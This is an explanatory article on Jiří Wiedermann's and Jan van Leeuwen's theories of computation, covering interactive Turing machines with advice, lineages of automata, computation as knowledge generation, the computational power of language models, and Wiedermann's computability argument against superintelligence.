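# Jiří Wiedermann on machine consciousness, superintelligence and AI beyond Turing machines

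## Wiedermann's career and his theory of computing beyond the Turing machine

Jiří Wiedermann (born in Ostrava on 28 February 1948) is a Czech theoretical computer scientist at the Institute of Computer Science of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague. His early work was in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve a problem. From 2000 on, he and Jan van Leeuwen, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, studied what computation is, whether some real systems do things that no algorithm can do, whether superintelligence is possible, and what a conscious machine would need. Much of this work is based on a model of computation that they published in 2001.

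Wiedermann studied at Comenius University in Bratislava and worked at the city's Institute of Informatics and Statistics from 1971 until 1993, when he moved to the Prague institute, according to the Czech Learned Society's profile *Wiedermann Jiří* (2010). The society dates his CSc., the Czechoslovak counterpart of a PhD, to 1981, while Academia Europaea's *Jiri Wiedermann* gives 1980. He became a full professor at Charles University in 2004. He directed the Prague institute from 2000 to 2012 and became its deputy director in 2017, according to *Jiří Wiedermann*, a profile by the Karel Čapek Center for Values in Science and Technology (CEVAST). The Institute of Computer Science's staff page, *Jiří Wiedermann*, lists him as a senior scientist in its Department of Artificial Intelligence. CEVAST also has a profile of van Leeuwen and helped to fund Wiedermann's part of their 2024 paper on language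 models.

His complexity papers deal with parallel computers and the computing power of neural networks. One of the better known, written with Jiří Šíma, appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1998. His partnership with van Leeuwen goes back to 1981, according to Utrecht University's *Joint Papers on Computation*. The first work on that list is a 1984 report on "array processing machines", an abstract model of parallel computing. The list has a gap after 1987 until 2000, when the papers on interactive computing begin, and is nearly continuous from then on. Wiedermann looked back on the partnership in a 2012 essay, *Thirty years of collaboration with Jan van Leeuwen*, subtitled "In search of understanding computation".

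### Turing machines and the halting problem

Alan Turing described his machines in 1936. Their purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, was to investigate the extent and limits of what can be computed. A Turing machine has a finite control, which is always in one of a fixed number of states, and an unlimited tape divided into cells. At each step the control reads the symbol in one cell, and a fixed table of rules determines what to write there, which state to enter and whether to move left or right. The whole input is on the tape at the start. If the machine halts, the tape holds the result, and nothing carries over to the next run.

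The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that any algorithm can run on some Turing machine. Nobody can prove it, because "algorithm" is an informal notion, but the evidence is good, since every serious rival definition has turned out to be equivalent. Boker and Dershowitz (2022) point out that one could replace "Turing machine" in the thesis with the lambda calculus or most programming languages.

A finite-state transducer is a much weaker device that turns input strings into output strings using a fixed number of internal states and no tape for intermediate results. With two states, it can report after each bit whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. But it can't check whether a string read once from left to right has as many zeros as ones, however many states it has, because the difference between the two counts can outgrow any fixed memory.

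Turing machines have limits too, and the halting problem is the standard example. Suppose a machine H could always determine whether a given machine halts when it receives its own description as input. We could then build a machine D that runs H on the description it receives, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "does not halt". Given its own description, D would halt exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The set of machines that halt on their own description is therefore *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it belongs to the set.

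### Interaction, unending operation and advice

In 2001 van Leeuwen and Wiedermann asked, in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, whether this picture still fits the way people use computers. A personal computer receives its input bit by bit, from keyboards and networks, and later input often depends on earlier output. It runs for years and keeps its data between sessions. People also install new software or replace components from time to time, which changes the program in ways that no earlier program specified. The classical model leaves out interaction, unending operation and programs that change. The last is called *non-uniform* computation, in which the program may differ from one input size to the next and no single algorithm need generate all the programs.

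Only the last feature adds power, and only when combined with the second. The computer scientist Peter Wegner had claimed that interaction alone takes computing beyond Turing machines. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001) disagree in *Beyond the Turing Limit*. They argue that interaction replaces finite strings with endless streams, but the machine's way of responding to them stays computable. A finite number of program changes adds no power either, since a designer could build them all in at the start.

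Their own model builds on the interactive Turing machine, which is an ordinary Turing machine with ports in place of its input and output tapes. At every tick the machine reads one symbol (0, 1 or a blank meaning that nothing arrived), writes one symbol out and does one step of work on its internal tape. It never halts, but any non-blank input must lead to some non-blank output after a finite delay.

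The next ingredient is *advice*, which is given by a function f that assigns a finite string f(n) to each positive whole number n. This advice function need not be computable. To look up f(n), the machine writes n on a special tape and enters a special state, and one step later f(n) appears on the tape. At time t, the machine can look up f(n) only for n up to t.

To prevent cheating, the authors place two restrictions on the advice, which they say they chose "quite arbitrarily". First, the advice may depend on the time t but not on the symbols the machine has read, since it could otherwise include the answer to the question being asked. An *oracle*, the stronger device that Turing introduced in 1939, does answer questions about the particular input. Second, the length of the advice may grow no faster than a polynomial in t, such as t² or t³, because a long enough string could hold the answers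 to all possible questions. The result is the interactive Turing machine with advice. Each advice string is meant to describe an upgrade, and van Leeuwen and Wiedermann prove that the model can produce exactly the same behaviours as a computer whose owner keeps changing its hardware and software.

With one bit of advice per input length, a Turing machine can decide a set that no ordinary Turing machine can. Suppose all Turing machines are numbered in a list, and let f(n) be 1 if the n-th machine halts on its own description and 0 if it does not. Given a string of n ones, a simple program counts them, fetches f(n) as its advice and prints it. A Turing machine that could do this without advice would solve the halting problem, because one could find any machine's number in the list, enter that many ones and read off the answer.

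The proof in the 2001 chapter is cleverer, since it uses a single string of n symbols, f(n), to handle all the machines whose descriptions have length n, of which there can be up to 2ⁿ. The string describes N, the machine that takes longest to accept its own description among those of that length that do accept. To decide whether another machine M of the same length accepts its own description, the program runs M and N side by side, one step each in turn. If M accepts by the time N stops, the answer is yes. If N stops first, M will never accept, because N is the slowest machine that does.

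That trick exploits the structure of the halting problem, but with longer advice a program can decide any set of binary strings without a trick. For each length n, the advice is a table of 2ⁿ bits (eight bits for n = 3), one for each string of that length in alphabetical order, with a 1 for members of the set and a 0 for the rest. The program looks up the right bit. The same program works for every set, so the difference between an easy set and an undecidable one lies entirely in the advice.

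The polynomial limit is meant to exclude such tables. It succeeds for an ordinary Turing machine with advice, which may consult f only at the length of its input, because at n = 100 the table would need about 10³⁰ bits. It is less effective in the interactive model, where it restricts fast answers more than slow ones. The clock keeps running, so a machine can read its n bits, output blanks for 2ⁿ steps and then consult f(2ⁿ), which may be 2ⁿ symbols long.

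### Lineages of automata

In *Lineages of Automata*, Verbaan, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2004) describe the same computing power that advice gives, but in a form that is easier to picture and looks more like evolution. (Peter Verbaan was a doctoral student of the other two.) A lineage is an endless sequence of finite-state transducers A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, in which each transducer's exit states are also entry states of its successor. A₁ processes the input stream until it reaches an exit state. A₂ then starts in that same state, which is all it inherits, and continues with the next symbol. There need not be any rule for constructing the sequence.

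They prove that lineages are *super-Turing*, meaning that lineages can produce input-output behaviour that no Turing machine without advice can. They take a set of positive whole numbers that no algorithm can list, and call its members n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on. They then build a lineage that prints n₁ ones and a zero, then n₂ ones and a zero, and so on forever. A Turing machine with the same output would be listing the set, which is impossible. The lineage's output does not depend on its input, so the uncomputable content can only come from whoever picked the transducers.

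Lineages and interactive Turing machines with advice can simulate each other. To simulate a lineage, the machine uses advice that contains the description of the next transducer. Whenever the current transducer reaches an exit state, the machine fetches its successor and continues from the shared state. To simulate a machine, the lineage processes the input stream in blocks of length 1, 2, 3 and so on. By the end of any block, the machine has used only a finite amount of tape and advice, so it can have reached only finitely many configurations (tape contents, head position and control state). The i-th transducer has one state for each configuration possible by the end of the i-th block, and its transition table incorporates the advice, so it can do what the machine would have done.

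For a machine that uses a lot of tape, the number of states grows exponentially. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's 2001 theorem shows that lineages whose transducers grow polynomially have exactly the power of machines with polynomial advice and only logarithmic working space.

Verbaan and colleagues prove that, with no limit on size, a lineage can realize any mapping from streams to streams in which the n-th output depends only on the first n inputs, subject to a technical condition on which streams count as valid. Their construction spreads the answer table over the generations by giving every possible beginning of the input its own state, with at most 2ⁿ states for n binary symbols.

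This matters for van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's Extended Church-Turing Thesis. In 2001 they claimed that interactive Turing machines with advice can describe any non-uniform interactive computation. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2024) broadens the thesis to "all effective information processing", with DNA, cells, brains and the Universe among the examples, and treats successive language models as a lineage. (Complexity theorists often use the name for an unrelated claim about efficient simulation.) Wiedermann and van Leeuwen grant that nobody can prove the thesis, and that a single computation outside the model would refute it. But if size and delay are unlimited, the model already covers everything except a system that responds to inputs it has not yet received. The extended thesis therefore rules out much less than the classical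 one, which makes it much safer but also less informative about any system that falls under it.

### Where the uncomputable part comes from

In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), the American logician Martin Davis raised the obvious objection that schemes said to produce uncomputable output start from uncomputable input, such as a physical constant with infinitely many digits that no algorithm can produce, so the result is unsurprising. Advice is this kind of input.

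Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann had seen the difficulty three years earlier. In their 2001 chapter, they discuss oracle machines, infinite families of circuits and neural networks with real-number weights, and concede that none of these counts against the Church-Turing thesis, because each relies on a part with no finite description. They add that nobody has found a finite physical device that could supply such a part. They argue that networked computers are different. They model the Internet with three functions of time, which give the machines online, the software on each and the delay of each message. At any moment, a finite table holds the values of all three, so the Internet has a finite description. People join, leave and reinstall software, and no algorithm determines in advance what they will do. The infinite, non-uniform part therefore comes from outside, a finite amount at a time, for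 as long as the network runs.

The mathematics is sound. If the changes never end and form an uncomputable sequence, the network can behave in ways that no Turing machine without advice could reproduce. The authors assume that the three functions are "in general non-computable" because users are unpredictable, but unpredictability is a weaker property. A good pseudo-random generator with a secret seed is an algorithm, yet nobody watching its output can predict it. Genuine chance would give an uncomputable sequence with probability one, but it would not help solve the halting problem, because a machine supplied with fair coin tosses cannot reliably decide any set that an ordinary Turing machine cannot.

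The 2001 chapter counts the person who upgrades a computer as part of its environment. If the upgrades arrived through an additional input port as a stream of descriptions, an interactive Turing machine without advice could follow the entire history, since the authors' simulation only reads each upgrade and continues with the new program. The history is therefore super-Turing only if the upgrades are counted as part of the machine rather than part of its input. Counting them as part of the machine has some justification, since people do regard an upgraded computer with its files intact as the same computer, but it is a choice about description and does not answer Davis's objection.

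*Beyond the Turing Limit* asks whether one can use such systems to solve a particular undecidable problem and answers, "(Un)fortunately, no". An observer can write down the advice only after the changes have happened, and a standard Turing machine can reproduce any finite part of the history, so no record of a real system could show that it had computed more than a Turing machine can. The 2001 papers prove that a network can simulate any interactive Turing machine with advice, provided a suitable agent feeds it the right upgrades. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen later partly retreated from this position. Their 2017 paper, *Non-Classical Turing Machines*, denies that the Internet can do this, because it has no means of guessing the advice.

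Wiedermann (2005), in *Autopoietic Automata*, studied transducers that produce their own offspring, with each parent using an algorithm to generate a modified version of its program. Given suitable inputs, such a family can evolve without limit, but it can compute only what an interactive nondeterministic Turing machine can. A nondeterministic machine's rules may allow several next steps, which in the classical setting adds nothing to what is computable. However long evolution by algorithm continues, it never exceeds the power of Turing machines. To exceed it, a lineage needs changes that no algorithm can produce, and the theorems don't establish whether any real lineage undergoes them.

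## Computation as knowledge, and what language models can compute

In 2013 Wiedermann and van Leeuwen turned from what machines can compute to what makes a process a computation. They proposed that a computation is a process that generates knowledge about some domain, a view they called *epistemic computation*. In 2023 they applied this view to language models. In 2024 they combined it with their earlier work on advice and lineages, and concluded that generating knowledge is in general not algorithmic.

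### Computation as a source of knowledge

In *What is computation*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2015) prefer to define computation by what it does for the people who design or use it. Most definitions start from a mechanism, and count as computation whatever a Turing machine or an equivalent device does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen object that such definitions are too broad to separate things that compute from things that don't, and that they tie the notion to particular machines.

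The formal definition dates from 2014. In *Computation as knowledge generation, with application to the observer-relativity problem*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen define a computation as having five parts: a theory T of the domain, an input ω, an output κ, a process Π and an explanation E. The output must follow from the theory and the input, and E must explain why the process produces that output from that input. The theory can be mathematical, but it can also be a map or a set of beliefs in ordinary language. It can even be false, in which case "knowledge" only means whatever follows from the theory.

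Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest whole number that divides two given numbers, fits the definition well. The domain is the whole numbers, the theory is arithmetic, and the input is the pair 48 and 18. The process divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats with the smaller number and the remainder:

- 48 = 2 × 18 + 12
- 18 = 1 × 12 + 6
- 12 = 2 × 6 + 0

The last remainder before zero is 6, so the output is "the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 6". Arithmetic proves this, since 6 divides both numbers and the only larger divisors of 18, which are 9 and 18, do not divide 48. The explanation of why the procedure works is separate from this proof. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 48 − 2 × 18, which is 12, and any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. The pair (18, 12) therefore has the same common divisors as (48,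 18), and so does the pair at every later step. The remainders keep shrinking, so the process must reach zero.

The theory and the process have to match. A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths, so it doesn't fit the theory of addition. Set to 2 and 3, it gives 6, and arithmetic does not prove that 2 + 3 = 6. But the definition is applied to one input at a time, which makes it too permissive. Set to 2 and 2, the slide rule gives 4, the correct sum, and anyone who knows how slide rules work can explain why. Both conditions hold, so the slide rule has computed 2 + 2 by accident. The 2014 paper mentions a version in which one process has to work for every input in a domain, but does not develop it.

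### Does computation need an observer?

The American philosopher John Searle argued that computation is not a physical property of anything, because a process computes only if somebody interprets it that way. This seems to make the notion of computation empty, because if interpretation is enough, a rock computes whatever anyone says it does.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen accept that computation depends on an observer, but they require the observer to supply all five parts. Anyone who claims that a rock computes has to name the theory, the input and the output, show that the output follows, and give causal evidence that the rock will produce that output. In an example of Searle's, someone drops a rock off a cliff, times the fall and works out the height from s = ½gt² (three seconds gives about 44 metres). Searle called the rock a simple analog computer. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen reply that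 the computer consists of the rock, a stopwatch and a person, and that a full explanation would have to cover Newtonian physics, the use of stopwatches and the person's ability to see and do arithmetic.

The conditions are still lenient. The 2014 paper counts measurements and experiments as computations, and it allows that a rock can compute its own melting point if there is an observer who knows enough geology. This fits poorly with the complaint, made a year later, that the traditional definitions are too broad.

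Once an observer has fixed the five parts, little else depends on the observer, at least in a formal domain. The observer chooses the theory, but 6 follows from arithmetic and the pair 48 and 18 for everyone. In *The Philosophy of Computation*, van Leeuwen (2015) describes a process that establishes that 2^57,885,161 − 1 is prime. The theory is Peano's axioms for arithmetic, and a certificate justifies the result. He calls computation both "observer-relative" and "intrinsic to relevant theory", and the second label seems better. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2019) nevertheless keep the first in *Understanding Computation*. In their later, more mathematical theory, a computation is a curve through a space of possible actions, and a spectator interprets the curve as a chain of knowledge.

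The 2014 paper also sketches a proof that dependence on an observer is unavoidable. If a program O could always determine whether a process is a computation, one could use the same trick as in the halting problem to build a process P that does the opposite of whatever O predicts about it.

This argument works only against an observer who has to decide without an explanation, a task the authors had set aside. Earlier in the paper, the observer receives all five parts, including the explanation, and only has to check them. If O rejects one explanation of what P does, a better one may still exist, so there is no contradiction. More importantly, undecidability does not make anything relative to an observer. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it halts, but whether a given machine halts does not depend on who observes it.

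The authors also discuss Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters, and people outside get the impression that someone in the room understands them. They ask only whether this person could find out that the room generates knowledge. They answer that a person with all five parts could check this but would still not understand Chinese, because they would lack the theory behind the conversation, which covers the language and the world its speakers talk about. Searle is therefore right about the person in the room. The room as a whole could explain its activities only if its design included such a theory, because "no computation can understand what it is computing unless it is designed so". That claim is hard to apply to language models, since whatever grasp of meaning they have comes from training, not explicit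 design.

### Knowledge and wisdom in language models

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2023), in *From Knowledge to Wisdom*, distinguish formal domains, such as the whole numbers, from descriptive ones, in which natural language expresses both the facts and the ways of reasoning about them. They place language models in the descriptive group and describe them as having a very large knowledge base (such as the contents of the Internet) and relatively short chains of inference.

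The two conditions of 2014 are hard to apply to language models. Anyone who has a model's weights can explain, in a sense, why it gave a certain answer, by repeating the arithmetic. It is much less clear whether the answer follows from the theory, because nobody has written the theory down. If the theory is supposed to be true of the world, a model computes something when its answer is true but not when it is false, even though the network does the same kind of arithmetic in both cases. The definition lets an observer avoid this by choosing a theory that includes the model's mistakes, but then every answer counts as knowledge.

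Much of the 2023 paper is about wisdom, the top level of a hierarchy that rises from data through information and knowledge. The American systems theorist Russell Ackoff said in 1988 that people would never be able to leave the generation of wisdom to automata. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen define wisdom as the correct use of knowledge, through effective behaviour, to create practical and ethical value. They count an agent as wise if it always meets a specification of how to do this in every situation it may face. By this standard, an automatic door is wise if it opens when needed and never closes on anyone. Because a door can satisfy it, the definition hardly answers Ackoff, who was thinking of ethical judgment and the pursuit of ideals.

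Wiedermann and van Leeuwen are more cautious about language models. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had argued that these models act without any intelligence. The two disagree, and appeal to "4E" cognition, the theory that thinking is embodied, embedded in its surroundings, enacted and extended beyond the brain. They call a language model indirectly embodied because it has no body but learns from texts written by people who have one. They make similar arguments for the other three features, and conclude that the models have an "illusory intelligence", which can produce illusory wisdom.

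The argument about embodiment would make a library indirectly embodied too, so their case must rest mostly on what a model does with the texts. They suggest that users ask the model for explanations and alternative arguments to tell sound wisdom from illusory wisdom. But the same model supplies these, so they help only if the user can check them.

### What a single model can compute

In their 2024 paper on language models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen examine what these models can compute. They call the paper "pre-formal" and give their proofs in outline. They treat a trained model as a deterministic program with fixed weights, finite precision and no outside memory. Such a program has only finitely many states, so some finite-state transducer behaves exactly the same way (Theorem 1).

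The transducer may have to be extremely large. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for 4,096 of them at a time can process about 10¹⁹²⁴⁷ different texts, and the transducer might need a separate state for each.

For the other direction (Theorem 2), the authors show how to build, for any deterministic transducer and any length n, a language model that simulates the transducer on inputs of up to n symbols. The transducer's rules become the model's words. Each rule specifies what to do in a given state on reading a given symbol, and the attention mechanism, which relates the words in the model's input to one another, picks out the rule that applies. They conclude that fixed models and transducers have equal power, within the limits of the model's input window (Theorem 3). That limit makes the result much weaker, because every function on inputs up to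 a fixed length is a finite table, so transducers are also as powerful as Turing machines on such inputs.

In Theorem 4, which deals with Turing machines directly, each of the model's words is a whole configuration of the machine, and a computation is a sentence made of these words. Since each configuration has exactly one successor, predicting the next word means computing the machine's next step. If the machine uses at most k cells of tape, the model needs embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words) of size proportional to k. It must also store the successor of every possible configuration, and the authors estimate the resulting size at cᵏ or more, where c is at least 2 and depends on the machine. With c = 2 and k = 100, that is about 10³⁰ entries for a tape that holds 100 bits, or a dozen letters of text.

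This is a lookup table in the form of a language model, and the proof assumes that training has filled it in. The authors leave open whether a model needs the entire table. It probably doesn't, because a Turing machine changes only one cell at each step, and a model that treated single cells as words could work with a tiny vocabulary.

They conclude from the finite number of states that "No LLM is Turing complete", meaning that no single model can do everything Turing machines can. This is correct, but the same is true of a laptop, which also has a fixed amount of memory.

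Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the same limitation by adding memory. He connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external store that it could read and write, without changing the model's weights. In each cycle, a simple program fetches a prompt from the store, passes it to the model and scans the reply for values to save and for the next prompt to use. The prompts encode a universal Turing machine (one that can simulate any other) with 15 states and two tape symbols. Fourteen states need one prompt for each symbol and the other needs only one, so the model has to answer just 29 prompts correctly.

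The difference between 29 prompts and 10³⁰ entries comes from where the tape is. In Schuurmans's system, the tape is outside the model. The model only has to act as the finite control, which a small table could also do, so the universality comes from the memory. The two results are consistent about the model but rest on different definitions of the system. A model that can save files and read them back later is closer to Schuurmans's arrangement, though the size of the disk limits its memory.

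Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also use the equivalence with transducers to explain what language models do well and badly. Transducers can handle only regular languages, those that a machine with fixed memory can recognize, and natural languages are more complex than that. They point out that any finite portion of a language is part of some regular language, so a model can still cope with texts of ordinary length. They attribute the models' weakness at simple arithmetic, logical inference and planning to tasks outside the portion covered in training.

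This no longer describes language models. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The result could not have been in any training set, because nobody had found it before. The theorem about transducers still holds, because it implies nothing about arithmetic or proofs of practical length. Laptops, for example, are also finite-state machines, and they are good at arithmetic.

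### Lineages of language models

Companies keep replacing their models with new ones. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen treat such a series as a lineage in which each model inherits the knowledge its predecessor built up.

The results match the earlier ones for lineages of transducers. By Theorem 5, lineages of language models can simulate any interactive Turing machine with advice, since each new model can have the latest advice built in. Theorem 6 is the converse, and Theorem 7 combines the two. The authors conclude that lineages of language models have super-Turing power.

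This is true of the class of all possible lineages, but it doesn't follow that any company is building a super-Turing one. In Theorem 5, whoever constructs the next model must already have the advice, and the proof doesn't show that training would supply it. If an algorithm takes the data and settings and outputs one model after another, the lineage stays within the power of Turing machines, like the self-reproducing transducers that Wiedermann studied in 2005.

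Real models also depend on new text and on their developers' decisions, which might conceivably form an uncomputable sequence. The uncomputable part would then come from people, as in the authors' account of the Internet, which again raises the question of whether to count those people as part of the machine. People will have less opportunity to contribute anything uncomputable as models do more of the work of building their successors.

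In a disclaimer, the authors say they mean only that interactive Turing machines without advice cannot simulate lineages, not that lineages can solve undecidable problems. Taken literally, the disclaimer conflicts with Theorem 5, which covers every advice function, including the one that answers the halting problem with a single bit for each n. In the matching lineage, the n-th model only has to output one fixed answer, yes or no. The disclaimer makes sense if it is about what people can do with lineages, since this one exists mathematically but nobody has a method for constructing it.

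### Is knowledge beyond algorithms?

The authors then ask whether knowledge is computable. They argue that if knowledge is what computations generate, and Turing machines are the general model of computation, then Theorem 6 implies that generating knowledge is a non-algorithmic process. But Theorem 6 shows only that machines with advice can do whatever lineages can, which would be true even if lineages were very weak. The argument requires Theorem 5, which shows that some lineages can do more than Turing machines.

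Even with the right theorem, the conclusion doesn't follow. The existence of super-Turing lineages leaves open whether the knowledge that people or models actually generate is algorithmic, just as the existence of uncomputable functions on the whole numbers doesn't make addition uncomputable. At least some knowledge generation is algorithmic, since Euclid's algorithm generates knowledge by the authors' own definition.

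Perhaps they mean only that some knowledge is beyond any algorithm. Their definition makes this hard to defend too, at least in formal domains, because it requires every piece of knowledge to follow from a theory. If someone can write down the theory's axioms and rules, a Turing machine can list everything that follows from them by trying all possible proofs in order of length. Non-algorithmic knowledge would have to come from informal theories, or from theories that keep changing in ways no algorithm determines. The 2014 definition allows for both, but the 2024 paper gives no example of such knowledge.

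Wiedermann and van Leeuwen also raise the possibility of redefining computability in terms of machines with advice. Generating knowledge would then be computable, but so would the halting problem.

### Understanding, the self and the body

The authors use Turing machines to approach the question of whether language models understand anything. A sequence of configurations records how a machine gets from input to output, and they suggest that one could regard this record as a formal proof that the machine understood what it did, though they grant that human understanding is different. They then compare two models. One writes ordinary text and chooses each word using a limited context and the background knowledge in its weights. They say the other, which simulates a Turing machine, chooses each configuration based on the whole history of the computation and so has deeper knowledge of its situation.

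This seems to be a mistake. A Turing machine's next step depends only on its current configuration, and anything erased from the tape is gone unless the machine kept a copy. The proof of Theorem 4 relies on this fact, since the authors remark there that the model need not track relations across long sequences.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's other argument, about concepts, adopts the view that human-like understanding requires internal models of external things and situations, of events, and of one's own state and "self". They think language models represent external things and situations well, and their own internal state to some extent, because text conveys these. They think the models fail with events because the models have no way to represent sequences of situations and actions. They think the models also fail with the self, which they find difficult even to discuss for something without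 a body. They expect more from machines with memory, sensors, motors and feedback, which might even approach an inner sense of what it is like to understand.

They offer no experiments as evidence of either failure. The first is doubtful by now, since a model can hardly produce a long proof without representing a sequence of steps. The second fits poorly with their paper from the year before, which argued that models gain an indirect embodiment from texts written by people with bodies. If such texts can teach a model about a physical world it has never touched, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen need a further argument to show that it cannot also learn a usable concept of itself.

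## Superintelligence, control and risk

In 2012 Wiedermann published a computability argument against superintelligence. He was responding to the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential growth to continue until machine intelligence was trillions of trillions of times more powerful than all of human civilization. Wiedermann argued that no such growth would let machines solve problems that people cannot solve even in principle. From 2021 he and van Leeuwen applied computability theory to the more practical question of whether anyone can check that a robot will always obey a rule.

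### The argument against superintelligence

Wiedermann assumes that minds are computational. Physics limits how much information matter can hold (the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates about 10³¹ bits for a kilogram in one litre), so a mind of fixed size has only finitely many configurations and is equivalent to a finite-state transducer. But people also learn from earlier generations and extend their abilities with instruments such as the Hubble telescope, which Wiedermann counts as part of the cognitive system. He models systems that develop in this way as lineages, which have the super-Turing power of machines with advice.

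Lineages that receive more uncomputable information can produce more behaviours, so cognitive systems form infinite hierarchies in which each level can do something that no lower level can. Wiedermann places human intelligence somewhere in these hierarchies, with infinitely many levels above it. The rest of his argument is meant to show that nobody can reach those levels, although the hierarchies alone seem to support the idea of superintelligence.

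For this he needs to locate the human level, and he uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts undecidable problems by the logical form of the question. The halting problem is in the class Σ1 because it asks whether *there is* a number of steps after which a program halts. A Σ2 question asks whether there is an x such that, for all y, a condition holds that an algorithm can check. For example, a program halts on only finitely many inputs exactly if there is a number x such that, for all y, it halts on none of the inputs from x to y within y steps. An algorithm can check this for any particular x and y, but even someone who guessed the right x would have infinitely many values of y left to check.

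Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann had designed a machine that matches the class Σ2. A red-green Turing machine never halts, and each of its states is either red or green. It recognizes an input if, from some point on, it stays green forever. To recognize a program that halts on only finitely many inputs, the machine runs the program on more and more inputs in parallel. It stays green except for a brief red flash each time the program halts on another input. If there are only finitely many such inputs, the flashes eventually stop. An observer never learns the answer, because another flash may always come. Wiedermann compares the colour changes to a person wavering between "yes" and "no" over a hard problem, and he proposes the thesis that Σ2 is an upper bound on human-level intelligence.

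He then uses the busy beaver problem to argue that more computing power would not help. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with k states and two tape symbols can make on a blank tape before it halts. For one to five states, the answers are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The last was only the best known candidate when Wiedermann wrote, but an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved it in 2024. He gives a lower bound of 10²⁸⁷⁹ for six states, and people have since found machines that run far longer. For ten states, a construction from 1964 gives more steps than a power tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes.

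No computable function grows as fast as these numbers. If one did, it would give a time limit for machines with k states, and any machine still running after that limit would never halt. This would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, but that problem is also undecidable. Exponential growth is far too slow. In the time one computer takes to run the 47,176,870 steps of the five-state record, a computer a trillion trillion times faster would run about 5 × 10³¹ steps, far fewer than 10²⁸⁷⁹.

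Wiedermann concludes that artificial systems cannot solve problems "qualitatively different" from those that natural systems can solve. The only promising exception he mentions is relativistic computing, which he leaves to physicists. In relativistic computing, an observer near a suitable black hole would receive the result of an infinitely long computation within a finite time.

### Does the argument work?

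Brute force cannot compute the busy beaver numbers, but people cannot compute them either. The problem also lies below the proposed ceiling, Σ2, because anyone who could solve the halting problem could compute the numbers by discarding the k-state machines that never halt and running the others to the end. If these numbers are out of reach for machines, and the same limits apply to people, as Wiedermann says, then human intelligence is well below Σ2, and there may be plenty of room between the human level and the ceiling.

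Wiedermann grants that his thesis does not imply that people can solve every problem in Σ2. But if people may never come close to this upper bound, it does not rule out machines overtaking them. The same bound applies to a pocket calculator and to a chess program that beats every human player.

His evidence for the ceiling is also thin. He cites the British physicist Roger Penrose, who suggested that human minds might decide Σ2 questions, but this suggestion doesn't set an upper limit on what minds can do. He also treats the proof that the halting problem is undecidable as a case of a human mind solving something from Σ2. But this is a single theorem with a short proof, and a Turing machine that listed all proofs in order of length would find it too.

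The two hierarchies also differ in that the levels of lineages depend on the amount of advice, while Σ2 depends on the logical form of a question. One bit of advice for each n is enough to answer one question for each n, and those questions can come from any level of the arithmetical hierarchy or beyond it. A system can therefore be low in the hierarchy of lineages and far above Σ2 in the arithmetical hierarchy.

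The most serious problem is the definition of superintelligence. Wiedermann equates it with solving problems that are beyond the human mind in principle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book popularized the term, defines superintelligence as intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains" (quoted in Wilks 2019, who is critical of Bostrom). An intellect could do this without moving up any hierarchy of undecidable problems. Wiedermann himself expects future systems to solve the problems people can solve "substantially faster and more reliably", which would meet most of Bostrom's definition.

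Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode*, handles this better by separating an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. He treats possible bounds on intelligence as a further question, and compares what superintelligent participants and ordinary human observers might experience. In these terms, Wiedermann argues for a bound on intelligence but concedes the explosion of speed. Machines that did a century of medical research in a year would change the world even if they decided no undecidable problems.

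People can also make progress on hard problems without brute force. Those who settled the five-state busy beaver proved that the remaining machines would never halt. A better mathematician, human or artificial, could settle more such cases without having a method for all of them. Wiedermann's own account of mathematical discovery supports this. He describes mathematicians as searching known results for pieces that fit together into a proof of one theorem, though that proof may be useless for any other. His description does not require the searcher to be human.

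### Levels of intelligence, bodies and a sentient cloud

Wiedermann presented a paper on a list of questions about superintelligence, *Is There Something Beyond AI?*, at a conference in Pilsen in November 2012. A later version, *Answering Curious Questions about Artificial Intelligence* (Wiedermann, 2015), became a chapter of the book based on the conference, Romportl, Zackova and Kelemen's *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In the chapter he answers eight questions. He repeats his 2012 argument about levels of intelligence and also notes that the levels are only partially ordered, so each of two systems may be able to do things that the other cannot. This makes "more intelligent than humans" a less simple idea than Kurzweil's single rising curve suggests.

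Wiedermann also argues that an agent needs a body to develop full intelligence but not to keep it. The agent uses its sensors and limbs to build an internal model of the world and memories of its experiences. If it then lost every part of its body except its means of communication, it would go on thinking inside the modelled world, like the brain in a vat in the philosophical thought experiment, but it could no longer learn new physical skills.

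Language models are hard to reconcile with this view because they never went through a stage with a body. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen later suggested that the models are indirectly embodied through texts by people who have bodies. This is one way to save the view, but it weakens the requirement, since the body no longer has to be the agent's own.

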